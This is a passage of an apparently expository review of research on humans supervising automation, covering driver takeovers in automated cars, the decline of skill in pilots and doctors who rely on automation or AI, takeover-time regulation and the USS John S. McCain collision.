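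Expectation probably does not fully explain the crashes. About 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Just before the object first came into view, the drivers who crashed were also looking at the road less than the others were. They were looking at the object by the end, but by then they may have had less idea of how the traffic was moving. Many of the drivers who avoided the object also said they had expected the car to act or had been unsure whether it would. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit something might remember trusting the car more than they had. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treated trust as associated with crashing and did not claim that it caused the crashes.

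The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. There was no other traffic, the obstacle was soft, and drivers knew they were in a study with staff in the car. Some may have assumed somebody would prevent a collision. All 76 encountered the object with the automation on, so the counts do not show how many would have hit it while driving themselves.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared responses to the same hazards with and without automation. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard. The one significant difference, for a pedestrian who did not step out, may have been due to chance. When a hazard did develop, though, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. Most people driving manually responded before the danger had fully developed. Since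 the automated condition was hands-off, some of the delay may be the time it takes to reach for the wheel. Even so, the results, like those of the Volvo experiments, suggest that the difference lies mostly in what happens after the driver has looked.

### Measuring whether a driver is ready

On a motorway, a car has to use signals it can record continuously to infer whether its driver could take over, because nobody can stop the traffic to question the driver. Besides gaze, sensors can record heart rate and sweating, which change with stress and mental effort, and laboratories can also measure brain activity. Steering and pedal inputs show a lot about how well someone is driving, but mostly after they have taken over, when it is too late to decide whether they should.

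Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested many of these signals together in a driving simulator. Participants had to take over for a pedestrian or a crash blocking the road. Before taking over, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a task that loaded their working memory. The researchers recorded heart rhythm, sweating, blood oxygen at the front of the brain and how the drivers handled the car, and the drivers rated their own workload.

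Researchers in one study predicted that extra tasks would make drivers' takeovers slower or less stable, but the type of hazard affected how drivers handled the car more than the tasks did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable when they responded to pedestrians, and faster and steadier when they responded to a crash. Drivers' bodily signals also varied with the extra tasks, but less regularly.

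A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver may have to wait for a pedestrian to finish crossing. The study also did not include reading or using a phone, which take the eyes off the road, so it is not evidence that distraction is harmless. The findings do count against computing a single readiness score from the driver alone, because the same person in the same state may be ready for a blocked lane but not for somebody stepping off a kerb.

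None of these signals would obviously have identified the Volvo drivers who crashed. They were looking at the hazard, and many were visibly surprised by it. They did not know that the car would not stop, and neither a heart monitor nor a gaze camera measures that. A system could perhaps infer it when a driver has seen a hazard and is doing nothing. But the system would have to recognise the hazard itself, in which case it could also warn the driver or brake.

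### Endsley's automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) generalized from several decades of such research to what she called the automation conundrum. She argued that as engineers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and able to handle a wider range of conditions, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when they have to.

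Figures in her 2018 presentation indicate the scale of the problem at the time. In California in 2017, Waymo's test cars drove an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements, occasions when the automation stopped driving. American drivers had about one crash every 491,641 miles. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many disengagements would have ended harmlessly. But someone driving 12,000 miles a year in such a car would have had to take over about twice a year, which is far too rare for a driver to keep expecting it, though still often enough to matter.

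The best-supported part of the claim is that adding automation lowers operators' awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision the machine made and found lower awareness with more automation. Willems and Heiney found a similar but less regular effect in trained controllers.

The part of Endsley's claim about reliability is much less well supported. Testing it requires giving people the same automation at different levels of reliability and comparing their takeovers. The 1993 complacency experiment did something close to this and found no significant effect of reliability, but it was too small to be conclusive. The Volvo experiments used highly reliable automation but did not compare it with a less reliable version. The link between trust and crashing fits Endsley's claim, since people presumably trust a system more when it rarely fails, but it does not test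 the claim. None of these experiments varied robustness.

Even if the whole claim is right, better automation does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operators mishandle one failure in ten, causing ten bad outcomes. If engineers cut the failures to ten a year and the operators, now out of practice and less aware, mishandle half of them, there are five bad outcomes. The operators mishandle failures at five times the earlier rate, but the number of bad outcomes has halved. The conundrum is most serious where a single mishandled failure would be a catastrophe, or where designers rely on operators to handle failures as well as they did before.

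### The dispute over complacency and lost awareness

Some researchers think this way of explaining accidents is empty. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that their field was prone to "folk models", everyday ideas about the mind presented as science, and took complacency as their main example. They objected that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specific things that can be measured. They also thought that no evidence could prove the models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

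Loss of situation awareness can be a circular explanation for an accident. If a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain, an investigator may write that they had lost situation awareness. When the only evidence for this is the crash, the finding restates the accident in psychological language. The same investigator would have called their awareness adequate if they had missed the mountain, so no outcome could count against the explanation. It can also do harm, because inquests and courts now treat losing situation awareness as something a person can be accused of. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of what people do.

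Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can model them on a computer. They also insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could disprove claims about them.

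The reply to the charge of circularity succeeds for situation awareness wherever researchers have measured awareness separately from the failure. Endsley and Kiris, for example, could have found that people with low awareness scores decided just as quickly as everyone else. The air traffic study is even better evidence that awareness and performance are distinct, since awareness fell while experts' ratings of the controllers' work, where they changed at all, improved. That result also weakens the case for using awareness scores to predict how well people will work.

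The reply helps much less when an investigator has only the wreckage and the flight recorder. Nobody paused the flight to question the crew, so the investigator has to infer their awareness from what they did, and Dekker and Hollnagel's objection stands. Complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, was not among the three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend, and the case for it is weaker. Experiments do show that busy people miss failures of consistent automation, but Moray's objection to calling this complacency still applies.

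The Volvo explanation, that the driver expected the car to brake, is better than either label because it identifies a specific false belief and suggests what to do about it. Victor and colleagues recommended that carmakers either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. But the evidence for that belief came largely from asking people after they had crashed, so this explanation could also be called circular. A stronger test would measure what drivers expect before the obstacle appears, or change their expectations and see whether fewer of them crash.

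Hollnagel and Dekker renewed their criticism of the field twenty years later in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). Investigators can address much of the objection while the dispute continues by reporting what information was available to the operator and when, what the operator did with it, and any evidence of what the operator expected the automation to do next.

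## How unused skills decline

Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade once automation took over the work. Researchers have since tested pilots and doctors with their automation switched off, and the results depend on the kind of skill. Holding an aircraft on its path by hand relies mostly on trained movements, while working out where the aircraft is, or which of two instruments is wrong, takes memory and reasoning. Some people never learned to work without the automation because it was already there when they started, so they need teaching rather than the practice a rusty expert needs.

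### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand skills held up well, but their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures, had deteriorated significantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They used a full flight simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

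In an airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows a pilot who is flying by hand which way to steer, and the flight management computer keeps track of the route. In the most demanding test of hand flying, pilots had neither the autopilot nor the flight director and had to judge every control movement from the basic instruments. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this on ordinary flights.

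The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when the autopilot was flying, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made few errors on the final approach and quickly noticed the ones they made. They had most trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which involves a lot of work in a short time. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments during this manoeuvre.

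The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training but had not practised it recently.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
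| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they made errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

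Pilots had similar trouble with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not go on to find out what. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots failed to compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off four times or more.

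About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also arise because less attentive people both daydream more and navigate worse.

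The study measured what the pilots could do, but without an earlier test of the same pilots it can't show how much skill they had lost. The 1971 experiment fills part of that gap. Casner's pilots also had less help than they would have had on a regular flight, because the researchers told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

### Why long-haul pilots flew less precisely

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without the autopilot or flight director, and compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

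An earlier experiment by Haslbeck's team shows how large the gap can be. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two groups chosen to be as different as possible:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
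| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Pilots who exceeded the licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The autopilot failed before the final approach, and pilots had to follow the runway's radio guidance beam by hand. The captains' typical deviation from the beam was more than twice that of the first officers, although the captains had over four times as many flying hours. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so this comparison cannot show that lack of practice caused the difference. The 2016 study is better evidence because it included both ranks in both fleets, though long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in other ways besides practice.

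These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors on the approach, those that pushed the needle showing the aircraft's deviation to the end of its scale. The German researchers measured every deviation and applied a stricter limit, so a pilot could be twice as imprecise as a colleague and still pass Casner's test. Casner also had no group of well-practised pilots for comparison, so he could not have detected a decline that all 16 of his pilots shared. His pilots volunteered, whereas the airline scheduled nearly all of the German pilots, and pilots who doubt their hand flying may be less likely to volunteer for a test of it. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots' hand flying becomes less precise without practice but usually remains usable.

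Pilots may not notice their manual flying skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five manoeuvres.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

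During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Four Polish centres installed one in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the examinations done without AI to check whether the doctors' own performance had changed.

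In the three months before the four centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

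The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each examination took.

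The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

Examinations with AI in the later period had an adenoma detection rate of 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The data also fit another explanation, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, that AI looks good in trials partly because it has made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

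Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. This would be more like the lapses of attention seen in people who monitor reliable machines, and doctors might recover from it much faster than from a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

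A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with and without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either, and it left out examinations by novices. The team included developers of the AI system, as the journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, pointed out.

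The follow-ups in 2026 have not settled the matter. In a letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two doctors noted that the Japanese centre had found larger adenomas and cancers more often in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of a doctor's skill, because it counts tiny and dangerous growths equally. Hidden differences between patients in the two kinds of room could also explain the result.

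Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and counted only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether doctors keep their unassisted skill, overlooking the Japanese one. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reported that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at US veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. This supports using the AI but does not show how those doctors would perform without it.

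### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when help is available from the start, in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

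The programmers with AI scored about 50 per cent on the quiz and the others about 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library worked.

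Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
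| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the code learned about as much as those without it, or more. However, they chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The groups were very small, and the highest score was the average of only two people. The randomised comparison is much stronger evidence, but it covers at most 35 minutes of learning, followed immediately by a quiz. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less with AI agents that write code without needing detailed questions, and such agents are now common.

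Longer studies also suggest that the kind of help matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with secondary school mathematics students. Those who used an ordinary version of ChatGPT got 48 per cent better grades in practice, but 17 per cent worse grades in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints improved practice grades without harming exam results. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some learned from the AI while others used it in place of practice.

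Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower improvement among most users. Among recent entrants who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards this style tended to have higher team scores, though the link was only borderline significant. The contest's qualifying rounds may have screened out people who had let AI do their practice for them. People may also solve more problems at the first attempt because they are good at programming, so the study cannot show that AI caused either result.

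### Whether practice and simulators help

Aviation has the most experience with remedies for skill decline. When Casner and colleagues wrote, a US pilot could legally fly alone in clear weather after almost two years away, but could not fly on instruments after more than six months away. The stricter limit reflects the finding that thinking skills fade sooner.

US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but do not set a minimum amount of hand flying. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in recovering from stalls, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. The European Union's aviation safety agency expects airlines to provide similar training in recovering from a loss of control. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines since 2022 to give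 pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand, but this guidance is not binding.

The main evidence for scheduled hand flying is that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely. This is good reason to expect scheduled practice to help, but it does not come from a trial in which some pilots got extra practice and others did not. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommended special training for long-haul crews, or letting them fly some short-haul routes. The type of practice probably matters too. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The researchers doubted that this was enough, because the flight director still works out which way to steer. Hand flying also does little to maintain navigation skills if the computer still manages the route.

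Simulators let pilots practise situations that would be too dangerous or too rare in the air. Casner and colleagues cited good evidence that even computer-based simulators may help maintain thinking skills. But simulator time alone does not guarantee precise flying. In the 57-person German study, all the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the captains still exceeded the licensing limits. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated more on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand.

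Practising a fault is also less useful if pilots know it is coming. The pilots in Casner's study who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they do in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in a simulator with 20 pilots. Those who had practised varied and unpredictable control problems coped better with a new, unannounced problem than those who had practised the same responses in a predictable way. This is direct evidence for training with surprise scenarios, but the experiment was small and did not establish whether the benefit would last the months until the next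 training session.

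## The handover: how long it takes and what goes wrong

Unlike an airline pilot, the driver of a Level 3 car has usually had no simulator training, and may be watching a film when the takeover request comes. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how quickly drivers respond. The average is under three seconds, but that is only the time until the driver's first deliberate movement of the controls, and some drivers take much longer.

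### From takeover request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway detects a crash blocking its lane. This is a system limit, a situation the automation cannot handle, so the car issues a takeover request while the crash is still some way ahead. The car keeps driving for the moment and may begin to slow down. The driver, who has been watching a film on a tablet, looks up, puts the tablet down, and reaches for the wheel and pedals. They also have to work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake or change lanes. The driver then makes a first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. The driver is now driving, but still has to steady the car and get past the crash.

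Takeover time runs from the request to that first deliberate input. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the automation stops coping, which here is when the car would reach the crash at its current speed. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject and proposed that cars should work out a new budget for each takeover:

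time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is extra time that designers add to allow for a wrong prediction and to leave the driver time for the manoeuvre. If the car predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and the buffer is 6 seconds, the request has to come 9 seconds before the crash. A driver who actually takes 5 seconds then has 4 seconds left to change lanes.

In some experiments, timing stops earlier, when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues left these experiments out. The time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, so it is a poor measure of how long they need to understand the situation and decide what to do.

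### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and is the source of the best-known average take-over time, 2.72 seconds. The averages in the individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This range reflects differences between groups tested in different conditions, not the limits of a single driver. The longest average came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown, of which they used about a third. In another study, people who only had to brake at a red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds.

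Response times also vary between drivers within an experiment. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take far longer and pull the mean above the typical time. Groups with longer average times tended to have a wider spread.

Zhang and colleagues looked for experiments that had changed one condition and kept the rest the same:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
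|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A request with sound, compared with a purely visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Holding a phone probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down. Zhang's team had found in a separate experiment that moving the arms to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they do not need to.

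Practice is a reason to distrust the 2.72-second average. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the responses came from people who had taken over only minutes earlier. A driver who gets a first request after weeks of trouble-free travel could easily be slower. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded, because they have no takeover time.

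Takeover times reported from real cars seem shorter than those from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But such records normally come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different takeover times, which suggests that the gap depends more on who was driving and what they were doing than on the use of a simulator. In a 2015 American test-track study, people responded to an urgent request in 2.1 to 2.3 seconds on average, much closer to the simulator figure.

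### Why a first input is not yet control

In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues observed drivers for a minute after they took over. The 20 participants sat in a real car body inside a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the automation drove. The researchers promised them a $15 bonus for a score of 100, so they had a reason to concentrate on the quiz. The car prompted them to take over for roadworks, missing lane markings, a sharp bend or a slow vehicle ahead, usually with ten seconds' notice and sometimes with five.

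On average, participants pressed the transfer button or the brake after 4.13 seconds. Their steering took much longer to settle. The proportion of steering made up of rapid corrections, which increase when drivers are distracted, varied more during the first 30 seconds of manual driving than during the next 30. Drivers also often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that there could be a gap of 15 to 25 seconds in which a driver has control of the car but may miss a hazard.

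The gaze figure probably exaggerates the delay. Each value covered 17 seconds, so even if a driver looked up at once, earlier glances at the tablet would still have affected the values for some time. The steering result does not have this problem, but it comes from only 20 people. No hazard appeared after a takeover, so the study shows that drivers were unsettled but not whether they would have crashed. An earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) found similar times of about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it.

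A fast takeover can be worse than a slower one. In a study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given 5 seconds before they reached an obstacle took over in 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers given 7. The drivers with less time braked more often and had less opportunity to check their blind spots. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that hard braking also endangers the traffic behind. A carmaker that judged its warnings only by takeover time might therefore choose the warning that startles drivers most, even if it leads to less safe driving.

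### Why more time helps only up to a point

Drivers given more time to take over generally do so more smoothly and crash less, but they also take longer to start. Schwarz's participants had 30 seconds' notice of their motorway exit, in three increasingly urgent stages of ten seconds each. A few took over during the first stage, after 7.6 seconds on average. The largest group waited until the last stage and took over after 22.4 seconds.

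Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between available time and takeover quality as an upside-down U. With too little time, drivers overreact or fail to avoid the obstacle. With more time, they can look around and plan, so they take over better. Eventually more time stops making the takeover safer, because drivers have already done everything useful, and the wait becomes inefficient and annoying. A request that comes long before any visible problem can also look like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it.

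This curve summarises a pattern across studies, but nobody has measured its exact shape, and researchers disagree on where it peaks. One team tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15. The car's speed matters too. In one study, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer by subtracting the takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten experiments. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time, but the buffers ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds. The average also depends heavily on which budgets researchers chose to test. Of the eleven experiments in the review's list, two tested only one budget, and in six the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested. Those researchers might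 have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

Setting the time budget separately for each takeover would avoid giving an alert driver and a drowsy one the same notice. The car would have to predict how long the driver needs to take over, for instance from where they are looking, what they are holding and how heavy the traffic is. It would also have to detect the problem early enough to give them that long. If the sensors first pick up an obstacle 5 seconds away, the budget is at most 5 seconds, even if the driver needs longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended better sensors and communication between vehicles, and expected little from further work on new kinds of warning.

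### An example at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second, so it travels 98 metres during the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. To estimate how many drivers would need longer than that, suppose that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of half that. These numbers are only an illustration, but many experiments have found a similar spread.

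Drivers also need time after their first input. In an experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. The last column counts all drivers who would have less than 4 seconds, including those who had not responded at all.

| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers per 1,000 with no input yet | Drivers per 1,000 with less than 4 seconds left |
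|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the mean takeover time) | 98 m | 407 | 1,000 |
| 5 seconds | 181 m | 64 | 970 |
| 7 seconds | 253 m | 13 | 329 |
| 8.72 seconds (the mean plus a 6-second buffer) | 315 m | 3 | 80 |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 1 | 28 |

If the time budget equalled the average driver's takeover time, about 41 per cent of drivers would not have touched the controls when the car reached the obstacle, and the rest would have too little time to avoid it. Seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, is enough for nearly everyone to touch the controls but leaves a third of them too little time for the manoeuvre. Adding the 6-second buffer cuts that to 8 per cent, if the car can detect the obstacle from 315 metres away.

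The real figures could be worse, because the curve includes nobody who is asleep or drunk. The curve is also the same for every time budget, although drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues warned against using their averages to decide what budget is safe, since accidents may result from extremely slow responses that experiments on a few dozen people almost never capture.

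### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Because drivers can be slow to take over, legislators require the car to act if nobody does. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving passenger cars with automated lane-keeping and is the main legal route to Level 3 driving on motorways. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h from January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

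The regulation's term for a takeover request is a transition demand, and the sequence runs as follows:

1. The car issues the demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must do so on detecting the problem.
2. Built-in screens that the driver was using for other activities switch off immediately.
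3. The car keeps driving. Within 4 seconds, it must make the warning more insistent.
4. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second, until it stops or the driver takes over.

At 130 km/h, the car would travel 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. It would therefore have to issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned event, and would stop about 19 seconds after issuing it.

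The 10 seconds are more than most experiments allow, but they are not guaranteed. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. Switching off the built-in screens does not stop the driver from using a handheld phone, which slows responses more than most other distractions. A car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

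### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers made little use of the higher speed limit. Mercedes raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot system to 95 km/h in Germany, but according to S&P Global (2026), it still worked only in certain conditions and places. Level 3 systems also deactivated regularly, which disappointed customers. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

By November 2026, private buyers could choose from few Level 3 cars, if any. *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) reported that BMW and Mercedes had dropped Level 3 from the revised 7 Series and S-Class. S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop it from the updated electric EQS as well. Mercedes had already withdrawn its Level 3 system in the United States, which Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described as the only one there for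 private cars. Honda, the other company with Level 3 cars on the road in 2025, had leased a hundred of them in Japan.

China had approved two models by October 2026, the Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S6. Neither is on sale to the public, according to an automatically compiled news summary, *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026). Selected companies run them on specified roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing, and people can try them only by hailing a ride. More models may follow, since Guangdong province urged carmakers in November to apply for approval and begin road trials, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026).

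Mercedes is now turning to Level 2. From the end of 2026, it plans to introduce a system in Germany and the United States that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes by itself. It will work at higher speeds than Drive Pilot did, but drivers will have to watch the road, which Drive Pilot did not require.

### The USS John S. McCain

Handovers between people can fail even with far more time. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when its helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering was working, but another station on the bridge was controlling it. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

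The crew controlled the ship's steering and speed from touchscreens, which could transfer either control from one station to another. According to the US Navy's account, as summarised in The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017), the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, so he ordered the crew to move speed control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. They moved the steering there too without realising it, and the helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to swing left.

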